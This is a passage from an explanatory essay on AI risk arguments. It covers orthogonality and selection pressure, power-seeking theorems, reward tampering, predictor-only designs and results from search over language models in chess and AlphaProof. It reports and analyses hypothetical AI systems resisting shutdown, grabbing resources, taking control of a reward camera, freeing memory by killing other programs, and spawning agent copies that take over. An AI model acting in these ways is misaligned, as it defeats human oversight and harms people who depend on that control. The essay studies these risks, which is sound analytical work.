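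The post doesn't quantify the disadvantage of carrying the goal. Suppose, for illustration, that the clip-maker's capacity multiplies by 1.58 each period, while that of a rival that doesn't carry the goal multiplies by 1.6. After eight periods of investment, the clip-maker is about 10% behind. After a hundred it has 28% of the rival's capacity, and after a thousand only a few millionths. A small disadvantage therefore hardly affects a short race but decides a very long one. If a developer started the clip-maker with ten times the rival's capacity, the rival would need about 180 periods to catch up.

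The usual reply to Land is that valuing intelligence as a means is enough. A paperclip maximiser can do science and collect computers as long as they lead to more paperclips, without valuing either for its own sake. The post accepts this but argues that it doesn't settle which kind of mind selection favours. In the worked example, the system that values capacity for its own sake pulls ahead in the last two periods, when the clip-maker stops investing. If rivals fought at the end of period ten and the one with the greatest capacity took everything, the clip-maker would lose. But a clip-maker that foresaw the fight would keep investing too, because it can't make clips after losing. It falls behind only if it fails to foresee the threat or if the goal itself slows it down.

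Land's argument is strongest when an agent fails to foresee a benefit. The clip-maker with a look-ahead of two never invested, because the benefit of investing lay beyond its look-ahead. An agent that values capacity for its own sake would need no look-ahead to invest. A built-in taste for learning can therefore substitute for foresight, which may be why curiosity evolved in animals that couldn't calculate how their knowledge would be useful. More hardware lets a search look further ahead and so reduces its need for curiosity, which supports the hardware condition in Pressman's argument.

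A reader of the post objected on different grounds, arguing that ants do very well by being closely fitted to their surroundings, and that simple programs that copied themselves using almost no resources might beat a few clever ones by being fast, numerous and varied. The reply was that ants aren't competing with people to control the future, and that people could change their environment faster than ants could adapt. That seems right about ants and people, but thinking takes energy and time, and selection favours it only where the benefits outweigh them. Competition therefore favours as much intelligence as is worth the energy and time it uses, and a far-sighted clip-maker would aim for the same amount.

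### Winning once

Another reply to Land is that a machine with a crude goal would have to survive selection only until it got far enough ahead to disable every rival. After that, nothing would be left to select against it.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* concedes that a capable system could value intelligence only as a means, and calls this the crux. It argues that ruling the world would still be very hard, because a system that won would have to watch for new threats, repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for dangers it couldn't fully predict. The post also argues that there is something contradictory about a machine that is clever enough to beat everybody but doesn't notice that its goal is an artefact of training.

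The first part of this answer shows that the winner would still need intelligence, but not that it would have to value intelligence for its own sake. A paperclip maximiser has reason to do the watching, repairing and policing. It could also understand where its goal came from and have no reason to mind, just as most people go on liking sugar even though they know evolution gave them the taste for it.

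Selection is weaker still on a system that developers build and fund. Commercial bananas have no viable seeds and would soon die out without growers to plant new shoots, yet they cover plantations across the tropics. In the same way, an AI system can have all the chips it needs as long as a company pays for them.

Developers also select, because they keep and copy the models that perform well. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper about how far natural selection can explain the development of AI, quotes a warning from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He said that if people don't program advanced AI correctly, natural selection will favour systems that put their own survival first. He therefore allows that programming could make a difference. Developers also choose by what they can observe, and they would see no difference between the clip-maker and the lover of capacity for the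 first eight periods. In the last two, only the clip-maker delivers anything a customer might pay for.

This protection lasts only while developers control what gets built and run. If AI systems competed with one another for centuries without that control, the small disadvantages in Land's argument would have time to add up, but that would not help anyone a paperclip maximiser had harmed in the meantime. The post itself suggests that most of the near-term danger lies in a brittle optimiser with access to automated laboratories, hacking tools and money, which is close to the machine Pressman describes.

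### Goals and changes of world-view

Taylor's objection would apply even to a mind with no rivals. Her obliqueness thesis is that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same. As an agent becomes more intelligent, its values tend to change, but different agents needn't end up with the same ones. She therefore rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and the idea that all minds converge on a single goal. She guesses that the truth is much closer to convergence, but admits she isn't sure exactly what she is guessing about.

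One of Taylor's arguments concerns consistency. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the same fruit and less money. A very intelligent agent would tend to get rid of such loops, but a less intelligent one can't do all the calculation that perfect consistency requires. Some sets of preferences therefore go more naturally with high intelligence than others, contrary to the strong thesis. However, the argument restricts the form of an agent's preferences and barely restricts their content. Wanting as many paperclips as possible is perfectly consistent, and Taylor accepts that even at the limit of intelligence the choice of goal remains open.

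Her argument about world-views bears more directly on paperclips. A goal has to refer to things, and an agent describes things in terms of its current theory of the world. Chemists once thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston. An agent that wanted to collect phlogiston would have to decide what to want instead when it learned about oxygen, and its old goal wouldn't determine the choice. Paperclips do exist, but a mind that described the world as quantum fields would still have to decide whether to count a simulated clip or one a few atoms thick. Taylor thinks paperclips make most sense as a goal to minds of roughly human intelligence and become more awkward as intelligence increases. She knows of no satisfactory general method for carrying a goal from an old theory to a new one.

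It's hard to say how awkward this would be in practice. A physicist who has learned that steel is mostly empty space can still count the paperclips in a drawer. Engineers can also attach a goal to a signal instead of a concept. For example, a counter that goes up by one whenever a clip drops into a box will work the same way whatever the predictor learns about physics. The crudest goals may therefore be the easiest to preserve. The system would then be pursuing the count, and might find ways to raise it without making clips, but this wouldn't make it value people or intelligence any more than a goal of making clips would.

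Human history gives the critics some support, but the comparison fits reasoning models much better than it fits a search with a hand-written score. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* points out that evolution gave people drives that helped them survive and reproduce, yet people invented birth control and monasteries, and an urge to explore the next valley eventually led them to map radiation from the early universe. If intelligence can change human motives that much, the post argues, there is little reason to expect a machine to stay as rigid as a bacterium swimming towards sugar. But people never had a separate evaluator, as a search with a hand-written score does. Their drives and knowledge developed in the same brain, and experience changes both. The goals and knowledge of reasoning models also developed together.

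The post also describes evidence that would count against its view, such as increasingly capable models that keep their literal training targets through major changes of world-view, or agents with narrow, rigid goals that regularly beat agents devoted to intelligence. AlphaZero doesn't qualify, even though it went from random play to superhuman chess with winning as its only goal. The rules of chess stayed the same throughout, so its goal never had to survive a change of world-view, such as a new theory of what a chess piece is.

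Taylor sees no good reason to doubt that something very close to a perfect maximiser with a fixed goal could exist in theory. She is much less sure that such a system is feasible to build or likely to exist.

### Thinking better of it

A sufficiently intelligent machine might realise that making paperclips isn't worth it. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a careful version of this objection in 2021. They reduced the case for existential risk to the premises that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argued that these two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first is about general intelligence, which matches or exceeds people in every relevant respect. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason in the service of whatever goal one has. In their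 view, a machine with general intelligence could reason about ethics better than any human, so it could see that killing everyone for paperclips is wrong and change its goal.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agreed that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its terminal goal, and thought it might sometimes do so. But he argued, using Bostrom's reasoning from 2003, that the machine would judge any new goal by the one it already has, so a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal of making paperclips in most situations.

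Häggström allows for exceptions and gives an example in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, the captor will make a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips and look after it. The maximiser calculates that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it replaces its own goal with the new one.

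Müller and Cannon also asked why a superintelligent Go player should be able to work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, but not that killing everyone is bad. Häggström answered that it can consider both ideas without accepting them. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. To an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", so killing everyone isn't bad in that sense if it makes no difference to its wins.

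This relies on defining "bad" by the agent's own goal, as Häggström recognised. A moral realist, who believes that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone wants, would reject that definition. Häggström left some of these issues unsettled but concluded that the argument for existential risk still deserves to be taken seriously. The realist would also have to explain why a machine that knew killing everyone was wrong would act on that knowledge, since an evaluator that counts paperclips gives it no reason to.

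The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and adopt a worthier goal. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips, but something like making paperclips until a better goal came along. Whether or not moral realism is true, this reply defends the possibility of a steadfast paperclip maximiser only by definition. It gives no reason to expect that a real system, trained on millions of books in which people reconsider what they want, would be steadfast.

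The answer also depends on the system's design. In an outside search, an idea such as "stop and ask whether this is worth doing" is a branch of the tree, which the evaluator scores by how many paperclips it leads to. This is how Häggström's argument applies to a search program, and it looks sound if the evaluator is hand-written. The machine Müller and Cannon describe, which reconsiders its goal and decides against it, becomes easier to imagine when the evaluator is a language model.

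### Similar pictures of the world

Pressman doubts the paperclip maximiser mainly because large models seem to learn similar representations. Yudkowsky had suggested that two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia, and Pressman thinks this looks wrong in practice so far.

One piece of evidence comes from embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent pieces of text. Two models may use completely different numbers for the same sentence, yet researchers have translated one model's embeddings into another's without a dictionary of matching pairs. This is possible only if both models arrange meanings in much the same pattern, with "cat" near "dog" and far from "mortgage".

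Pressman's other evidence comes from adversarial examples, images with a little carefully chosen noise added so that a network mistakes an apple for a dog. The noise doesn't fool people, and critics took this to show that networks see nothing like what people see. Pressman cites work by Madry and colleagues, and later by Fort and colleagues, on training methods that greatly reduce the problem without fully solving it. The changes that fool a network trained in this way start to make sense to people. To make it misread a handwritten digit, for instance, an attacker has to make the digit look like a different one.

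These findings support a claim about how models represent the world, but Pressman grants that they don't settle which goals a system will pursue. He argues that models learn similar representations and then diverge in their final layers, which turn those representations into answers for a particular task. In his view, talk of a vast space of minds was always meant to show people that a tree search could be given many different goals. Two systems with the same predictor could therefore pursue opposite goals.

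The similarity makes some feared outcomes less likely. If a predictor already has a humanlike concept of harm, developers can refer to it when they write a goal instead of giving the system something to count. But the similarity also weakens the argument that a crude goal would be hard to preserve when a system's world-view changes. If large models keep human-scale concepts as they grow, a very capable one will probably still have a concept of a paperclip.

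A reader of Pressman's essay objected that models don't converge in personality, quoting an OpenAI employee who said that repeating the reinforcement learning with only a different random seed gives a model a slightly different character. Pressman replied that this kind of training doesn't tend to converge the way learning to predict a huge body of text does. The model learns from its own output, so early accidents reinforce themselves and it can get stuck in habits that a different run would have avoided. The differences the employee described were small, but a reasoning model acquires much of whatever goals it has through reinforcement learning, so even on Pressman's account, models that share a picture of the world may not want the same things.

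## Why might a search for a harmless goal lead to seeking power?

For eight periods out of ten, the clip-maker built up capacity exactly as an agent whose terminal goal was capacity would have. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different terminal goals would share instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. If this is true, a search with a harmless goal could still compete with people for electricity, land or control of the off switch.

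The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal-seeking systems of almost any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, guard against damage and gather resources, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. In 2012, Bostrom made the more careful argument that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because achieving them would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of terminal goals and situations.

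Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a system that only wants to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers to look for proofs. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined such a machine turning the whole planet, including its people, into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The thesis that harmless goals can lead to seeking power covers a wide range of goals but not all, because a system whose goal is to do nothing has no use for money.

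### Counting the goals that favour survival

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaced examples like these with theorems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) explains the central idea with a simplified game of Pac-Man that can end in only three ways.

```
          left  ──► ghost (Pac-Man dies)
start ──┤
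          right ──┬──► cherry
                  └──► apple
```

Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 points, and nobody has decided which ending gets which number. There are six ways to assign the numbers.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

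Staying alive is the better choice in four of the six reshuffles, and any three different numbers would give the same result. If going right led to a thousand possible endings, the ghost would be the best ending in only one in 1,001 reshuffles. The best ending is more likely to lie on the right because more of the endings are there, so the result doesn't depend on an instinct for survival.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by averaging how well an agent could do from a given state *s* if its reward function *R* (the list of how much each state is worth) were drawn at random from some distribution:

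$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

$V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. The reward at each step counts γ times as much as the reward at the step before, where γ is between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts the reward for *s* itself, because the agent is already there, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of such a number. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three states to choose from, it has 3/4.

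The main theorems show that if the futures one action opens up include a relabelled copy of all the futures another opens up, then for any reward function, at least as many of its reshuffles favour the first action as favour the second. This exact symmetry is rare outside small examples, so Turner and colleagues also proved a more widely applicable result about agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For any given resting state, such an agent avoids ending up there under most reshuffles. Being switched off is usually a single resting state, so these agents tend to avoid it.

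The proofs assume a finite number of states and an agent that always knows which state it is in and always makes the best possible choice. Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also give a small example in which the action that leads to more power is usually not the best choice. One action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first is the best choice with a probability of only one in three.

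Real systems seldom make the best possible choice, so Turner and Tadepalli looked for a weaker condition and found that the system only has to be retargetable. For every setting that sends Pac-Man to the ghost, swapping some of the values must produce a setting that sends him to the fruit. A program that walks into the ghost whatever its settings isn't retargetable. If swapping values turns each ghost setting into *n* different fruit settings, and no two ghost settings produce the same one, then at least *n* times as many settings send Pac-Man to the fruit as to the ghost.

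A weak learner may not be retargetable. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an early deep-learning program called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no change of reward could make it fetch a sword from another room. A program that explores further will go for the nearby key or the distant sword, depending on which earns more reward. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, and so more likely to seek power under most reward settings.

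A search that runs outside the language model is retargetable almost by design, because engineers can replace its evaluator without changing anything else. The effect of replacing it depends on whether the evaluator scores actions or outcomes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the evaluator assigns arbitrary values to the moves, four settings in five lead to death. If it assigns them to the screens that could appear a thousand steps later, nearly every setting sends the player down the ladder, because nearly all those screens can be reached only if the player survives. Turner and Tadepalli consider systems that score actions less worrying than systems that score outcomes, but also less useful.

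### Goals that people choose

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that the power-seeking theorems don't establish the third claim. Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjectured that agents would go on to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

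Thorstad also objects to the counting, because developers don't assign rewards at random. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffled the true moral values of these four acts, helping would usually not come out best, but that gives us no reason to expect a fairly decent person not to help her.

His neatest objection replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The agent might count sheep in one state and goats in another. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Then either developers can make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all the dreams are much alike, in which case counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

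I think this defeats the counting argument as a forecast of what real systems will do, but it offers no protection against a search that counts paperclips. Such a search gives every dream a score of zero, so the number of dreams makes no difference. If someone has already chosen the goal, we don't need to count the alternatives, only to ask whether staying switched on leads to more paperclips, and it usually does.

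Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also chose desires at random and used decision theory to see which biases remained. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving one's desires, which Bostrom had predicted. Thorstad reports a third bias, towards keeping options open, and notes that the list is short. He also cites Gallow's point that disempowering people might close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to deal with. Bales and colleagues reply that Gallow's negative results depend on choosing desires at random. That objection seems fair, and it applies equally to Turner and colleagues' theorems. Neither approach describes goals that a company has chosen and trained into a product.

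*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that an instrumentally rational agent needn't preserve its goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. These are real gaps in a theory of all possible agents, but the way a search program works settles both questions. For such a program, promoting a goal means raising the predicted score, and if changing the evaluator is one of the options, the program scores that option with its current evaluator.

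A separate argument is needed to show why an agent would seek resources. Thorstad describes a model published in 2015 by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which the universe consists of regions filled with bits. An agent gains one unit of energy by permanently scrambling a 1, and it can use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its score is the number of 1s in each region times that region's weight, added up across all regions. Suppose the region where people live contains a hundred 1s and a factory region contains a hundred 0s. If the factory has a weight of 1 and the human region a weight of 0, the agent scrambles everything in the human region and fills the factory with 1s. It does the same if the human region has a weight of 0.9, because each exchange loses 0.9 and gains 1. It leaves the human region alone only if that region's weight is at least as high as the factory's.

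Thorstad answers that designers would naturally give the human region a large weight and could easily do so. It is easy in the model, where the weight is a single number. But a programmer who writes an evaluator to count paperclips gives people a weight of zero just by not mentioning them. To give people a proper weight, the programmer would need an evaluator that measures how well their lives are going, and Byrnes said nobody knows how to write that part of LeCun's design.

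The critics' objections therefore weaken the claim that nearly any advanced AI would seize power much more than they weaken Pressman's argument, which concerns a system with one crude goal. Such a system will take resources from people if it can predict that more resources would raise its score, can get them, and loses nothing by taking them. Each of those conditions depends on how developers built the system.

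### Why chess programs stay on the board

Omohundro began his 2008 paper by arguing that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being switched off and try to break into other machines to copy itself. Chess programs have been superhuman since about the 1990s, and they don't do this.

Chess programs seek power on the board. A strong program tries to gain material, open lines and a safe king long before its search finds a checkmate, because these help with nearly any plan. It doesn't seek power outside the game because each of its parts deals only with chess.

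| | Chess program | Search over a language model with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Positions of the pieces | Most of what people write about, including computers, money and companies |
| Actions | Legal moves | Messages, code, purchases |
| Evaluator | The result of the game | Often something in the outside world |
| Look-ahead | Ends with the game | As far as the predictions are any use |

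A chess program can't plan to protect its power supply, because its search covers only chess positions. A thousand times more hardware would let it search further down the same tree of moves, but none of those moves affects the power supply. More hardware therefore isn't enough to make a search dangerous, even if it makes the search superhuman. A language model's training text, however, includes information about power cuts, cloud computing prices and what companies do with failed products. If the model supplies the predictions, the search can consider renting a second server as it would any other plan.

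A system that fit any row of the table poorly would be less dangerous. One that could only print proposals could do less than one with a bank account, although it could still try to persuade whoever read them. A short look-ahead would also help, since the clip-maker never invested when it looked only two periods ahead.

People drew the same comparison in 2024 while discussing OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, had written a post criticising o1 for relying more heavily on reinforcement learning, which in his view makes it more important to specify the right values exactly. In the discussion below the post, one participant described chess as a bounded universe in which instrumental convergence stays contained. A chess program gains only a little influence in our world, because people enjoy playing with it. Language models interact with the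 real world in far more ways, so a similar skill at searching through their knowledge could produce a worrying amount of real power-seeking.

Another participant agreed that chess was an extreme case and expected more realistic systems to develop instrumental goals, at least locally. But they thought developers would have commercial reasons to limit those goals. An AI that spends a long time seeking power isn't doing the job its customer paid for, so methods that prevent this would make the AI both safer and more capable.

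That argument is convincing for short jobs, because a coding assistant that spent its first week acquiring servers would lose its customers. It's less convincing for an AI asked to run a business for a year, because raising money, getting access to systems and keeping them running are part of that job. The developer would want the AI to be good at all three and to stop when appropriate.

### Could a game-playing program reach its own machine?

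In an earlier online debate, one participant pointed out that even superhuman chess and Go programs had never tried to shut down other programs on the computer to free up memory for themselves, and doubted any theory that predicted they would. Another replied that a tree search would never find such a move. A third then worked out how a program like AlphaZero might learn to do it anyway.

A wide search tree uses a lot of memory. When a computer runs out, its operating system may shut down a program to free some, and it doesn't always choose the one that used up the memory. If AlphaZero's programmers forgot to limit the size of the tree, the operating system might shut down other programs instead. The search would then have more memory and examine more positions, so AlphaZero would play better for the rest of the game. AlphaZero learns from the results of its searches, so training could reinforce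 exploring very widely early in the game until the other programs are gone, even though the network would never represent those programs.

Nobody in the debate claimed to have seen this happen, and the participant who proposed it accepted that it would depend on the details. If the network only supplies values to a standard search, the benefit might look like random noise, so the idea is more plausible for versions in which the network itself controls how the tree grows. A cap on memory would prevent it entirely. One critic concluded that an hour reading the source code would be more useful than hours of philosophy.

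In the story, the search compares chess moves and can't consider anything else. The training process compares versions of the network by how well they do, so anything that affects their results, including the machine's memory, can affect the comparison. To contain such a system, developers would therefore have to check what influences its training scores as well as what its search can represent.

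### Selecting for results

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay in the form of a story, takes this further. Its main character has built a language model whose limitations seem reassuring. The model has no wants, no memory between runs and no sense of itself as a particular machine, and it can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. The main character asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When asked for a better way, it replies with a short program.

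The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. In the story's "true ending", the owner reads the program and sensibly doesn't run it. The essay then describes what might have happened if the owner had run it. The program might have crashed, or placed a dozen unwanted orders. Or one copy of the model might have written code to keep track of the time, because the other copies were badly coordinated. Later copies then add error handling, a shared database and access to more computers, until one branch works so much better than the rest that it shuts them down.

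The model gives a good answer to a question, and for a hard enough question, a good answer may be to set up an agent. The model can do this without having the goal of making paperclips or becoming an agent. In the metaphor of the title, optimality, meaning selection for whatever works best, is the tiger, and agents are only the teeth it kills with. The essay compares this with human history. People discovered DNA while working hard to gain medicine and knowledge, not as part of a terrorist plan to end the human race, and their work made biological weapons possible.

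The story doesn't explain why a predictor would give such a good answer. Training a predictor selects for likely text, and the likely answer to a question about paperclips is the name of a shop. An answer far better than anything in the training data would be a poor prediction of what people write. The essay itself calls the quality of the answer a coincidence.

A search can make a rare plan likely to be chosen if the evaluator favors it. Suppose that one in a thousand of the plans a language model proposes involves setting up an automated agent, and that the evaluator scores this kind of plan above all others. Someone who takes the model's first suggestion gets such a plan 0.1% of the time. A search that generates 5,000 plans and keeps the best gets one more than 99% of the time, because the chance that none appears is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The model is the same in both cases and has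 no wants. The essay is therefore more convincing about a language model combined with search than about the plain predictor in its story.

### Agents that take control of their reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a good enough planner might act against people even if they rewarded it for exactly the right thing. They imagined a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. From everything the agent has seen, its reward could depend on the number on the box or on whatever number is in front of the camera. It can test which is true by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

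Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent has 1,000 rounds left. If the reward depends on the box, the test wastes one round and the agent loses at most 0.6 in reward. If it depends on the camera, the agent can get a reward of 1 in every round from now on, a gain of 0.4 × 1,000 = 400. The test is therefore worthwhile if the agent thinks there is more than about a 0.15% chance that the reward depends on the camera. If the test works, the agent has a reason to stop anyone from taking the paper away. It can always make this a little more certain by using more energy and removing more threats, which Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue would bring it into conflict with humanity.

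They listed six assumptions. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its world. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of finding things out. It has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers intended. It loses little by testing which hypothesis is right. Its actions are varied enough to make taking control possible. It can beat people in a contest if winning is possible. They accepted that most of these assumptions can be disputed. They also suggested ways to avoid the problem, such as building agents that imitate people or that plan only for the near future.

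The argument fits AIXI very well, because AIXI learns about its reward by receiving it, but it fits other designs less well. A search whose evaluator counts the paperclips in each predicted future has no reason to cover a camera, since that doesn't make any clips, though a search that pursues the reading on a clip counter has a reason to tamper with the counter. The argument is also doubtful for systems that learn through reinforcement. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward changes a network during training but needn't make the network pursue reward, just as someone who learned to cook by being praised may now like cooking for its own sake.

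### Leaving the planner out

All these arguments require something that selects plans for their results. Developers could therefore try to build a very strong predictor and stop there.

In 2023, Evan Hubinger and four colleagues proposed giving a predictive model a situation and asking what would follow. For instance, it could predict what a safety researcher would write after a good night's sleep, and repeat this for every day of a long project. They thought that prediction was easier to reason about than most other things people might train an AI to do, and that a trustworthy predictor could greatly speed up safety research.

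They also found a danger that exists even if the predictor has no goals. If someone asks for a brilliant paper from the future, the prediction depends on who would have written it, and the most likely author may be a hostile AI. An accurate prediction would then be manipulative. They suggest specifying a world in which people did the work without AI, but the more impressive the requested paper, the less likely such a world becomes.

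Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hostile AI already exists, and a 10% chance that it would fake the requested breakthrough if it does. If people had a 10% chance of making the breakthrough themselves, a real breakthrough by people would be about a hundred times as likely as a fake. If they had only a 0.1% chance, the two would be about equally likely. Asking for a modest advance is therefore much safer than asking for a complete solution.

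In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a more thorough version called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. The other weighs those theories to answer questions, and gives its answers as probabilities. Scientist AI treats what people say as evidence to be explained, whereas an ordinary language model learns to imitate their words. Bengio's group wants to use Scientist AI for scientific research and as a guardrail for AI systems that do act. It would estimate the probability that each proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high.

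Thorstad similarly suggests an agent that ignores any act people would probably judge catastrophic. Both ideas add a constraint that a crude goal lacks, based on a humanlike understanding of harm. But a constraint on a strong search has to withstand over-optimisation. If the search tries thousands of plans and the constraint wrongly allows one dangerous plan in ten thousand, the search may well find that plan, especially if it scores better than the safe ones.

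Someone could also turn a predictor into an agent. Hubinger and his colleagues warned that training a second model to choose actions that lead to futures a predicted human approves of might be enough to produce general AI. Even that training may be unnecessary, since neither King's proposed agent nor Tree of Thoughts required retraining the language model. A competent programmer could write a basic search of this kind in an afternoon.

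Asking a frontier model a reckless question costs very little, even though training the model is very expensive. Hubinger's group worried about less careful companies that would soon have equally good predictors, and about people inside a careful company. An employee might ask about their great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or check share prices for the year they plan to retire, and expose themselves to a manipulative answer. Leaving the planner out therefore protects people only if the developer controls who can use the predictor and what they can connect to it, which it can no longer do after publishing the model's weights.

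## What have experiments with search over language models shown?

Search is easy to add to a language model, but it helps only if its evaluator can tell good options from bad ones. In chess and formal mathematics, where developers can build very accurate evaluators, search has made language models much stronger. When the evaluator is a network that imitates people's judgements, searching harder improves the results for a while and can then make them worse.

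### Board games

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) compared search by an outside program with search inside the model. The team trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on written records of chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960, a form of chess with a shuffled starting position. Given a position and a move, the model writes out the new position, lists the legal moves and estimates each one's chance of winning. For chess, it learned these estimates from Stockfish, a very strong conventional program. Because the model both predicted positions and evaluated moves, the outside search could run without a program that knew the rules of chess.

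| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

These ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 286-point lead, the gap between the top and bottom rows, wins about 84% of the available game points. From 100 simulations upwards, each doubling added about 50 Elo points. The ratings are estimates, because Schultz and colleagues calculated them from games against Stockfish, whose own ratings come from games too fast for their search to play. Stockfish at full strength stayed well ahead, at 3474. Search helped more in Connect Four, where 100 simulations added 244 points and 1,000 added about 400.

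The search could look ahead this well because the model almost always predicted the board correctly. On randomly generated positions unlike any in a normal game, it wrote out the next position correctly 99.6% of the time. If errors are independent, it would get through twenty moves without a mistake about 92% of the time, compared with about 36% for a model that was right 95% of the time on each move. Language models that predict what people or markets will do are unlikely to come close to either level of accuracy, so looking many steps ahead is much less useful outside games.

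Schultz and colleagues also trained a version of the model to write out the search itself, and it played better when they let it search wider and deeper. In one position its initial estimates favoured the wrong move, but the written search found the only winning move. They left open how to build an equally good evaluator for ordinary conversation, where there is no engine like Stockfish to learn from.

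### Mathematical proofs

AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, combines a language model with a tree search and an evaluator that doesn't make mistakes. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each action in the search is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. Lean carries out the tactic and returns whatever still needs proving, so the system doesn't have to predict the result.

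AlphaProof's language model has 3 billion parameters. It first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then trained on about 300,000 steps from proofs written by people. After that it trained on about 80 million formal problems, which a second language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. Even a wrong translation was useful for training, because it still gave AlphaProof a statement to prove or disprove.

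AlphaProof's evaluator subtracts a point for each tactic, which favours short proofs. When a proof splits into parts, only the longest part counts, which steers AlphaProof towards dividing problems evenly. For example, a proof split into parts of 3 and 10 tactics scores −10, while one split into 6 and 7 scores −7, although both have 13 tactics in total.

Hubert and colleagues measured how many unseen problems AlphaProof could solve with different amounts of computing time per problem, on Google's AI chips (TPUs).

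| Computing time per problem | Past olympiad problems | Putnam problems (undergraduate competition) |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Further training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Further training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times longer let AlphaProof solve another 10 to 12 problems in every hundred. With larger compute budgets, it also generated many variants of a problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on them before trying the original again. The fully trained system solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 simulations. Earlier, less-trained versions could not match this even with vastly more search.

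AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days, far longer than contestants get. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and the two systems' combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal.

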